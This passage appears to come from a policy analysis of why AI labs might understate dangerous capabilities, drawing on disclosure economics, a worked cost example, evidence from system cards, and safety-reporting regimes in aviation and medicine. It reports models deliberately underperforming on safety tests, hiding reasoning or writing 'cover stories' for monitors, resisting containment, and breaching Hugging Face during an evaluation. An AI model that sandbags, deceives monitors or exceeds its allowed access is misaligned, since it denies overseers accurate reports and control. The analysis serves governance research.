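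The conditions are demanding, though. Grossman limits the result to statements that buyers can easily check after the sale. A statement of a diamond's weight qualifies, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to check. A lab's statement that its model has not reached a capability threshold falls in between, because the threshold has a written definition but the lab's own committee judges whether the evidence meets it. Milgrom concedes that he also assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

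### How untested firms provide cover

Unraveling also depends on buyers knowing that the seller has looked in the box. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would move the share price, such as earnings forecasts. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) recounts one answer, which is that outsiders often can't tell whether a firm has any information. A firm that has learned nothing can't prove it, so a firm with bad news can pass for one that never looked.

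Suppose that half of the apple sellers have never opened their boxes, that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that buyers pay for the number they expect. An unopened box holds 50 on average. Silence no longer proves that a box is empty, so buyers will pay for about 41 apples when they see no label, and any seller who has counted fewer than that does better by keeping quiet. If 90% of sellers have looked, the cut-off falls to about 24. Even if 99% have looked, sellers who have counted fewer than about 9 apples still do better by keeping quiet. Similarly, Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has information.

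This also hurts sellers who never looked in their boxes, because those boxes hold 50 apples on average but sell as if they held 41. Similarly, a small lab that couldn't afford a biology trial would face some of the suspicion that a lab hiding a result deserves.

Someone who reads a system card that doesn't mention nerve agents therefore can't tell whether the lab skipped that test or disliked the result. The lab might also have left the result out because publishing it would help attackers or plaintiffs. Gilson, in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, summarises an argument by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia that when disclosure itself harms a firm, silence may mean only that the firm wanted to avoid that harm. A bigger penalty for disclosure therefore discourages labs from publishing and also makes their silence less suspicious.

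### The decision to test

Unlike the sellers in these examples, whose knowledge is fixed, a lab chooses whether to test its models, and what it expects to happen afterwards affects that choice.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, studied owners who can investigate an asset before they sell it. Owners who may withhold bad news have too strong an incentive to investigate, and a duty to disclose is an improvement. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that the duty no longer gives the ideal outcome if owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, as AI labs surely do.

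*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) finds that firms selling dangerous products test less when they must publish the results. Testing is worth more to firms that can withhold results, for two reasons that a duty to disclose removes. A firm that gets a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one that never tested, and a firm that doesn't test loses sales because buyers suspect it of hiding something.

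A duty to disclose can still be worthwhile. Buyers learn the bad news that firms find, but they miss some good news that firms would otherwise have looked for. Polinsky and Shavell showed that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and found no simple condition that determines which. They expect firms under a duty to disclose to test too little, because a firm can't capture all the benefit its customers get from the information. In the simplest case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm gains exactly half of what society gains.

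The same results hold under a negligence rule, because firms that take due care owe nothing, so their customers still bear the harm and care about the risk. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm however careful it was. Its customers can then ignore the risk because they expect full compensation, so whether the law requires disclosure makes no difference.

Neither case fits an AI disaster well. Polinsky and Shavell consider harm to customers, but most victims of a biological attack would never have paid for the model. Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, so full compensation is also unrealistic. Customers therefore put less pressure on a lab to test than on a drug company, and the reactions of courts and governments matter more.

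*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) opens with the example of the Coors Brewing Company, which paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, although the state would never have known of the violations if Coors had not investigated.

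A firm that investigates itself becomes easier to catch. Suppose a leak does 100 of damage, and the regulator detects half of the leaks at firms that have audited themselves but only a fifth at firms that haven't. If the fine is 200, an audited firm expects to pay 100, so it will repair any leak that costs less than 100 to fix. A firm that hasn't audited itself expects to pay only 40 for the same leak. If the repair would cost 70, society wants the firm to find and fix the leak, but the firm would rather not know about it. When auditing doesn't change the chance of getting caught, as in Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, ordinary strict liability works well, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico.

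Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer to raise the fine for firms that did not investigate. In the leak example, the fine would have to be 500 for these firms to expect to pay 100 as well. But regulators can't easily observe how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest proxies, such as whether the firm disclosed the problem itself.

AI labs are in much the same position as Coors. When a lab runs a test, it creates records that plaintiffs can use even if it published nothing, and it could have avoided creating them by not testing.

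Dye points out that when a government punishes firms for hiding what they know, a firm can escape punishment either by disclosing its information or by never acquiring any. Raising the damages for concealment can even reduce disclosure among firms that do have information. In an earlier draft with the same title, Dye (2015) explains that buyers who expect damages if the seller turns out to have hidden something will pay more for an asset sold in silence, which makes silence more attractive. For AI, the incentive to avoid acquiring information matters a great deal. The effect on prices probably matters little, because a stranger harmed by a model never paid for it and a fine goes to the state.

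### A worked example

The figures below are invented. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts do not agree even on the best methods for modelling AI risks, so nobody could supply real figures with much confidence.

A lab is about to release a model that has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability. A test costs 2 and always gives the right answer. If the model has the capability, safeguards costing 20 would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 2%. A disaster would cost the lab 1,000 in liability. If the lab discloses the capability, it also pays a penalty, d.

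If the lab doesn't test, it adds no safeguards, and its expected cost is

0.3 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 30.

If it tests, and adds safeguards and publishes when it finds the danger, its expected cost is

2 + 0.3 × (20 + d + 0.02 × 1,000) = 14 + 0.3d.

It can also test, add the safeguards and hide what it found. Suppose that the liability for a disaster then triples, because a jury would punish the lab for concealing what it knew. The expected cost is

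2 + 0.3 × (20 + 0.02 × 3,000) = 26.

The lab picks whichever option costs it least.

| Situation | Not testing | Testing and disclosing | Testing and hiding | The lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure penalty | 30 | 14 | 26 | Disclose |
| Disclosure penalty of 60 | 30 | 32 | 26 | Hide |
| Penalty of 60, and an expected fine of 25 for hiding a danger | 30 | 32 | 33.5 | Don't test |
| Penalty of 40, and the same fine | 30 | 26 | 33.5 | Disclose |

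With no penalty for disclosure, candour is easily the lab's cheapest option. At a penalty of 60, the lab hides the danger, which is bad for outsiders, but it still fixes the problem. The government then introduces the fine to make the lab more honest. Hiding now costs too much and publishing still costs 32, so the lab stops testing. Because it no longer knows when to add safeguards, the expected damage from disasters rises fivefold, from 6 to 30.

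The fine can encourage disclosure. If the disclosure penalty were 40 and there were no fine, hiding would cost 26, the same as disclosing, and the lab would have no reason to prefer candour. But the fine only produces disclosure if the disclosure penalty is below about 53, where disclosing costs as much as not testing. Above that, any expected fine of more than about 13 for concealment leads the lab not to test.

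The alternative is a duty to test, which is the remedy Pfaff and Sanchirico propose. If the disclosure penalty stays at 60 and the fine for hiding stays at 25, the lab will test and disclose as long as not testing costs it more than 2 extra, which is small compared with the other two penalties. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that a duty to disclose would have no drawback if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate.

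### What happens when the assumptions fail

For any set of figures, a lab prefers disclosing to not testing as long as

d < (q₀ − q₁)L − s − c/p,

where q₀ and q₁ are the chances of disaster without and with safeguards, L is the liability, s is the cost of the safeguards, c is the cost of the test and p is the chance that the model is dangerous. In the example, that is 80 − 20 − 6.7, or about 53.

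The most doubtful assumption is that the lab would pay for the whole disaster. If it went bankrupt after paying 500, the limit would fall from 53 to about 13, so a much smaller disclosure penalty would stop it testing. A lab that thinks danger unlikely is also easier to deter from testing. If p is 5% instead of 30%, the limit is 20, because the lab pays for the test every time and rarely learns anything from it.

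The example also assumes that the lab can't add the right safeguards until it has run the test. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume the same about pollution, since a firm can't fix a leak it hasn't found. But some AI safeguards, such as filters on questions about weapons, don't depend on a precise test result. Adding them to every model without testing would cost the lab 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 26, which is cheaper than leaving an untested model unprotected. The fine would then do much less damage, because the public would still get the safeguards and would lose only the information. Cutting the disclosure penalty to 40 would no longer be quite enough, since disclosing would cost the lab the same as adding safeguards to every model without testing. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4, although it had also tested that model.

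Courts may be less lenient towards ignorance than the example assumes. Juries have awarded punitive damages against companies that failed to study a danger properly. If liability tripled for a lab that deliberately avoided testing, as it does for one that hides a result, not testing would cost 90 and no sensible lab would choose it. But plaintiffs would have to show that the lab avoided testing deliberately, which is hard when the lab can say it was short of time or no good test existed.

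Hiding the danger may be safer for the lab than the example suggests, because the tripled liability and the fine both depend on someone discovering what the lab knew. If nobody ever found out, hiding would cost 14, and a lab that cared only about costs would hide the danger however small the disclosure penalty was.

The example gives good results no value, but in practice they help a lab with customers and regulators. If a clean result were worth 10, the lab would gain 7 on average by testing. With the penalty at 60 and the fine in place, disclosing would then cost 25 and be the lab's best option. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, this benefit keeps firms testing. It only helps if outsiders can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, since otherwise the lab can get the benefit without looking very hard.

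The penalty that matters is the one a lab expects when it decides whether to test. If another lab's executives believe that Anthropic's warnings caused the export-control order of June 2026, they will expect a larger penalty, even if they are wrong about the cause.

The penalty can also be too low. If the government rewarded disclosure by waiving liability for the disaster itself, the lab would have no financial reason to pay 20 for safeguards. Something similar seems to have happened with pollution. Guerrero and Innes found that broad immunity for firms that audited themselves raised toxic emissions, while more limited protection reduced them.

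### Six ways to understate a danger

The lab in the example either tests perfectly or doesn't test at all, but a real lab can also test badly. Suppose the law requires a test, and the lab can satisfy it with a perfunctory one that costs 1 and never finds anything. If the penalty for disclosure is 60, the lab's total cost is 31 with the perfunctory test and 32 with an honest test and disclosure, so the duty to test achieves nothing. If the penalty is 40, the honest option costs 26, so a lower disclosure penalty also makes the lab more likely to test properly.

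A better testing rule is hard to write. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. A regulator would have far more trouble specifying tests for a model that can do thousands of things, some of which nobody has thought of yet.

An evaluation may be called sandbagged if a developer runs or reports it in a way meant to make its model look less capable than it is. (Some researchers use "sandbagging" for a model that underperforms on purpose, which is a different problem.) Most of the ways a lab could understate a danger are forms of sandbagging, but it could also skip the evaluation or withhold the results.

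| Method | What the lab does | What would help to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | Produces no result, so there is nothing to publish or hand over | A list of the tests that a careful lab would run |
| Elicit weakly | Gives the model few attempts, poor tools or too little time | An outside tester who repeats the test with more effort |
| Choose an easy benchmark | Tests textbook knowledge, so that even a high score proves little about building a weapon | A harder test, closer to the real task |
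| Report selectively | Publishes the reassuring results and leaves out the others | A complete list of the tests the lab ran |
| Soften the wording | Describes a worrying result in mild terms | The scores behind the description |
| Keep the model internal | Uses the model for its own work without selling it | Reports on internal use |

Weak elicitation can greatly change test results without anyone falsifying a number. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 attempts, testers who let it try once will probably see it fail, while testers who give it 50 attempts have a 92% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An outsider would struggle to tell a deliberately weak effort from an honest one that ran out of time before a launch.

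Milgrom's paper models selective reporting with a salesman who has many facts about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few of them. The salesman picks the most favourable facts, but the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown, and so isn't fooled. A reader of a system card could reason the same way about three reassuring results out of ten, but only if the reader knows there were ten. If the lab doesn't disclose that, it will look as if all the lab's results were good.

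Softening its wording may be the easiest way for a lab to avoid these penalties. A lab with an inconclusive biology test could truthfully write either "we cannot rule out that the model helps novices" or "we found no evidence that the model helps novices". The second would be much less useful to plaintiffs, but it could still mislead readers if the test was too weak to detect such help.

Keeping a model internal is the most expensive way for a lab to avoid public disclosure, because the lab gives up the revenue from selling it, unless the model is worth more to the lab for research than as a product. Under SB 53, the public may never see a summary of the risks of an unreleased model, because the required reports on internal use go to the state.

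## Whether labs understate what their models can do

A lab that expects its candour to be used against it has a motive to make its models look weaker than they are. It is harder to tell whether labs do this, because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities has several possible causes.

### Three explanations for one low score

Suppose a lab reports that its new model solved 2 of 20 hacking problems, and a year later outsiders get the same model to solve 12.

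A lab's test may understate what a model can do because the lab sandbagged it, for example by deliberately withholding useful tools. The model may also have underperformed on purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how a model could "play dumb" during a safety test to escape further oversight, then show its dangerous abilities after release. A third possibility is honest under-elicitation, where the lab's staff tried hard but failed to bring out the model's full abilities, for example because they had a week and outsiders had a year.

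The score in the system card is "2 of 20" in every case. The transcripts may also look much the same, with the model trying a few approaches and giving up. The cases differ in the developer's intent, which labs don't publish, so outsiders would need internal messages or a witness to prove that a developer sandbagged a test.

Testers can check whether a model is underperforming by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say this can help distinguish apparent underperformance from a real limit. But the method may be becoming less reliable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story"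 for the people monitoring them. A lab may therefore not know why its own model scored badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

The explanations can also overlap. A team might investigate every surprisingly high score, in case a bug caused it, but accept every low one because it lets the launch go ahead. Nobody on that team would have lied or even decided to test badly, yet the published scores would be too low.

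Outside auditors can't yet determine whether labs understate what their models can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They define four levels of audit, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

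### Late, missing and thin system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for help with biological weapons and hacking but published no results, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Amazon also withheld the results of attacks it had staged on its Nova models. xAI published no extensive card for any version of Grok until Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

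The better model reports also had gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published reporting standard. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored each item independently, and the companies could object before the scores became final. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The best figures for Claude 4 and Gemini were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19.

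All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria on every test. None gave a sample question, fully described how it elicited the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Readers therefore lack the most useful information for judging whether a lab tried hard enough.

Reports by outside testers have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

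### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running measure of disclosure is an annual index that scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. All six companies below lost points.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 information |
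|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The index's researchers |
| Google | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The index's researchers |

Part of the fall comes from how the scores were measured. Wan and colleagues changed the criteria substantially in 2025 and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. Much of the rise in 2024 had come from companies disclosing new information in reports they wrote for the index, and in 2025 several important companies didn't write one. But this can't explain the whole fall, because Meta did submit a report and still lost about half its score, while Anthropic submitted nothing and lost only 5 points. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, as AI21 Labs did with the energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

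However, the index is a poor measure of whether labs understate danger. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models, so a company could lose 20 points without hiding anything about biological weapons. Companies generally published tests of abilities and risks, though with too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

### What happened when others ran the tests

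The most direct evidence of understatement comes from cases where someone outside the lab got a higher score from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for the version of Claude Sonnet known as 3.6, although the evaluation group METR had already got 0.51 from it. Anthropic reported 0.24 for the next version, Sonnet 3.7. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for 3.6 was therefore ten times the improvement Anthropic reported from 3.6 to 3.7.

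Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, possibly for a good reason. Deliberate concealment seems unlikely, because METR had already published the higher score.

Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, after giving the model one attempt. It later recalculated the score using several attempts and got about 0.72. On a simple pass-or-fail task, a model with a 15% chance of success per attempt would show a similar jump if given eight independent attempts. DeepMind corrected the figure itself, which suggests that the mistake was honest, or at least that the company was willing to fix it. But anyone who had relied on the original score would have badly underestimated the model.

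In the third case, the format of a test hid a real improvement. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, a virology exam in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the exam, later asked the models to identify every correct answer. On that harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI's version was probably too easy to show the difference between the two models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can hardly have chosen its format to avoid that method.

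A low score isn't the only way to make a model look weak. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemistry and biology results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

Stein-Perlman calls the post's examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples also all concern models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

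Outside testers sometimes find less capability than a lab's own rating suggests. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, although the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. This can happen because outsiders often have less time or access than the lab. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. When testers only have the public version of a model, its safeguards can also hide what it can do. An outside test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a lab's low rating is correct.

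### Stronger models inside the labs

A system card can describe the model on sale accurately while revealing little about the lab's best one. On November 24, 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or to stop training new ones.

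If this is right, the public record understates what the labs can do, perhaps by a lot. But the labs have been fairly open about the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and OpenAI said an unreleased model had helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Charnock and colleagues mention in their paper on internal deployments that Anthropic also published detailed test results for Mythos, including a large leap in hacking ability, before releasing it. The labs have been much less open about how badly they control these models.

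The employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These complaints are serious, but none describes anyone being told to weaken a test or soften a system card. The closest account is an older one in Florida's suit, where the OpenAI employee complained about the testing of GPT-4o. That employee described pressure to launch quickly, which can lower a score even when no one is worried about legal consequences.

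OpenAI told Mills in reply that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

### Dangers the labs declared anyway

Labs have also repeatedly declared dangers they could not prove. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not determined that the model needed them. That July, ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI rated High in biology, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company determined to look harmless would have cited that doubt to justify a lower rating.

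Critics can answer that these ratings came late. OpenAI had earlier described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests it reported for o3 in April, the model matched or substantially beat human experts, and OpenAI still rated it below High. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 but not to the smaller Sonnet 4, and Stein-Perlman could not tell how it had decided that Sonnet 4 fell below the threshold. So although a precautionary rating shows that a lab doesn't always choose the most convenient answer, the lab's other ratings could still be wrong.

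The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence too. Anthropic volunteered that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, a disclosure that did not help its sales. OpenAI's admission that its models had breached Hugging Face was less voluntary. It came on July 21, a week after Hugging Face reported the breach, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI could have stayed silent, but there was a considerable risk that someone would trace the attack to it.

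The published incidents also don't give a good idea of the total. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes the same report's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Many of the incidents may be trivial, and a company that is still investigating one has not necessarily hidden it. But outsiders can't check how the labs choose which incidents to announce.

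### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on. Each company made its discovery independently. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years, but rescheduled the move for the first half of 2027.

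They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they had used, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

This is good evidence against a general policy of understatement, because the companies publicly disclosed that unreleased models could do something alarming. They also defended the testing that revealed it, arguing that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them and that early discovery gives defenders time to act. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2, and the companies were partly explaining news that was already public. Disclosing the finding also advertised how capable their models are, unlike admitting that a filter failed.

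The statement is most useful as an example of companies withholding information for an innocent reason. Publishing the methods would help attackers break systems that nobody has replaced yet, so the companies would have withheld the methods even if no court or agency could use them. The missing dates are harder to explain this way. Publishing the dates might reveal which models made the discoveries, but it would also let critics calculate how long the companies waited before warning the public.

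### Other reasons for saying less

Any gap in a lab's reporting could partly reflect fear of a disclosure penalty. Most gaps have an ordinary explanation, and each explanation suggests a way to check whether that fear also played a part.

| What the lab does | Ordinary explanation | Sign that it feared a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a system card weeks after launch | Staff ran out of time | The cards with the worst results come out latest |
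| Says less about training data and computing power | Trade secrecy | It says less about risks as well |
| Shows no sample questions from a weapons test | The questions could help attackers, or future models could learn the answers | It won't show them to vetted reviewers either |
| Stops relying on a biology test | New models all pass it | It doesn't replace the test with a harder one |
| Publishes little about its internal models | Competitors would learn its plans | It tells regulators little too |

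Pressure to release quickly probably explains a good deal of any understatement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models within about a week around the start of September 2026. A lab that waits a month to improve its elicitation may launch after three competitors.

Trade secrecy is consistent with the fall in the transparency index, since competitors would most like to know about training data and computing power. Labs may also have a legal motive, separate from fear of danger claims, because a detailed description of training data would help future plaintiffs. Authors and publishers have sued labs over the works they trained on, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025.

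The risk of misuse justifies some omissions, but not all. OpenAI has published a partly redacted test question, and Reed and colleagues argue that labs can generally redact questions this way without losing the information readers need. They add that publishing a single example would preserve much of the benefit of keeping a test private.

Saturation, where every strong model scores near the top of a test, explains why labs drop old results, but it doesn't explain one change in Anthropic's reporting. In its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said its models now did so well on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, that it no longer considered the tasks valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, according to Stein-Perlman, it said only that the models were below the threshold, without repeating that warning. This looks like softened wording, but it could equally be careless editing, and Anthropic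 was open about the limits of its biology tests when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026.

These explanations do least to explain why labs don't say what test result would change their minds. Such a statement would take little time to write and would rarely help attackers or competitors, but it would give a plaintiff or an attorney general a standard to hold the lab to. Labs may also leave it out because they don't know what result would change their minds, as the science of these tests is young.

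Comparing companies gives some evidence against a strong effect of the law. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much each company cares about it, not industry-wide pressures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among models that anyone can download. In the cards of the 500 most popular, the number of safety-related words depended on the developer and had almost nothing to do with downloads. If developers wrote their cards mainly with lawsuits in mind, we would expect the most widely used models to stand out in some way. But counting words is crude, and IBM has fewer alarming findings to report than a frontier lab.

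### Disclosure after the legal actions of 2026

No published study seems to have measured whether labs disclosed less after the export-control order, the Pentagon's designation or the lawsuits of 2026. The 2025 transparency index came out before all of these events and before SB 53 took effect, so none of them can have caused the fall in its scores.

The little evidence from later in 2026 doesn't suggest that labs were disclosing less. Free Systems' *Model Cards* indexes 28 cards from nine labs, and 14 of them date from July to September 2026, after the government had lifted its controls on Anthropic. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards collected by September 10, and the longest from OpenAI is the card for Astra, at 28,000 words. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 still had sections on biological threats, hacking, self-improvement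 and internal use, as the contents of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show.

A long card can still be evasive, however, and Campsie and colleagues complain that the cards have become so long and so different that readers struggle to compare them. SB 53 also makes it harder to compare disclosure over time, because its publishing requirements may have increased disclosure while the lawsuits reduced it. The suits filed in October and November are too recent to have had much effect on the cards published so far.

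### A study that could settle it

A better study would compare what labs publish with what independent testers find, before and after a sudden legal event. The order of June 12, 2026 would be a good choice because few people saw it coming.

The researchers would repeat the dangerous-capability tests in the system card of every major model released in the year before or the year after the order. They would use the exact version the lab had tested, with its safeguards switched off. Every model would get the same tools, number of attempts and amount of staff time, ideally more than the few days that outside testers often get now. The testers would not know the published scores or release dates. Perfect blinding is impossible, because models have recognisable styles and often give their own names, but separate graders could mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

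The gap between the new score and the published one measures how far the lab understated the model. A wider gap after June 2026 would not be enough to show that the order caused it, since newer models' full abilities may be harder to draw out, or labs may have tested in more of a hurry. The researchers would therefore also repeat some harmless tests, such as mathematics, where labs want high scores. Haste should widen the gap on both kinds of test, while fear of a penalty should widen it only on tests of dangerous capabilities.

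Suppose that before the order the average gap was 6 points on dangerous tests and 4 on mathematics, and that afterwards the gaps were 15 and 5. The estimated effect would be

(15 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 8 points.

Tests of dangerous capabilities would give clearer evidence in biology than in hacking, because labs have a reason to try hard for a high hacking score, which can attract security customers. But the order was about hacking, so the researchers should report the two separately. They would also have to count the tests that labs stopped running or publishing, because they can't measure a gap when a score is missing.

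The main weakness is the small number of models. If the difference between the two gaps typically varied by 10 points from one model to the next, a study with 14 models on each side of the date would detect an effect of about 11 points roughly four times out of five, but would miss an 8-point effect nearly half the time. Researchers also learn less from several models from the same lab than from the same number from different labs. Testing more abilities per model would help somewhat.

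The labs would also have to cooperate by keeping old versions of their models available and giving others access to them without safeguards. The labs with the most to hide would have the least reason to agree, unless a regulator required it. Even a clear result would not show whether a lab had deliberately weakened its tests or its staff had just stopped looking as hard. Someone would still have to read the lab's internal messages to find that out.

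## How other industries protect candid safety reports

Nobody has measured whether AI labs hold back warnings because they expect others to use those warnings against them. Lawmakers have long suspected pilots, hospitals and factories of holding back safety reports for the same reason and, without waiting for proof, have often protected people who report dangers. American law protects them in at least five ways.

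| | Who tells whom | What the law protects | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (since 1975) | Pilots and other individuals tell NASA | The reporter's identity, and often the reporter's licence | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations |
| Medicine (since 2005) | Hospitals and doctors tell a patient safety organization | Analysis of what went wrong | Medical records and other original documents |
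| Environment (since 1995) | Companies tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The company, from some or all of the punitive part of a fine | Serious harm, repeat violations |
| Software (1998–2001) | Companies tell the public, or answer a confidential survey | Statements about the year 2000 problem, in private lawsuits | Regulators' cases, securities filings, sales pitches to consumers |
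| General evidence law | Nobody has to tell anyone | Repairs after an accident and, in some courts, internal reviews | Earlier repairs, most routine reviews |

### Aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA. *NASA ASRS Reports*, an AOPA guide for pilots, says the investigation revealed how little safety information the industry shared. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting program.

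Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can fine them and suspend their licences. In August 1975, four months after its safety reporting program began, the agency handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works now. Anyone, including controllers, mechanics and flight attendants, can report a hazard or a mistake. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, sends it back and keeps no copy, then deletes anything else that might identify the people involved. The FAA is not allowed to ask for the report or use it to punish anyone.

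The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources. If a controller notices a pilot straying into closed airspace, the agency can find that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot can prove, with the stamped strip, that NASA received a report within 10 days. The mistake must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no violations in the previous five years.

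When someone reports a crash or a crime to NASA's safety reporting program, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with that person's name still on it. The program therefore deals mainly with near misses, which rarely injure anyone who would need the report for a lawsuit. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings.

AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to get the waiver. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. In 1979 the FAA moved to narrow the original waiver, and critics warned Congress that safety would suffer. NASA now receives many times as many reports a year as it did then. Heavier air traffic and airlines forwarding their staff's reports explain some of that growth, but the narrower waiver didn't end the program.

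It is much harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented, because flying has become far safer since 1975 for many reasons, including better aircraft. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to send in and, according to the FAA, fewer than a fifth of the reports enter the program's database.

### Medicine

Hospitals worry more about lawsuits than pilots do because many hospital errors injure someone. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can report errors to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies what went wrong and suggests improvements. Health insurers and regulators can't serve as one.

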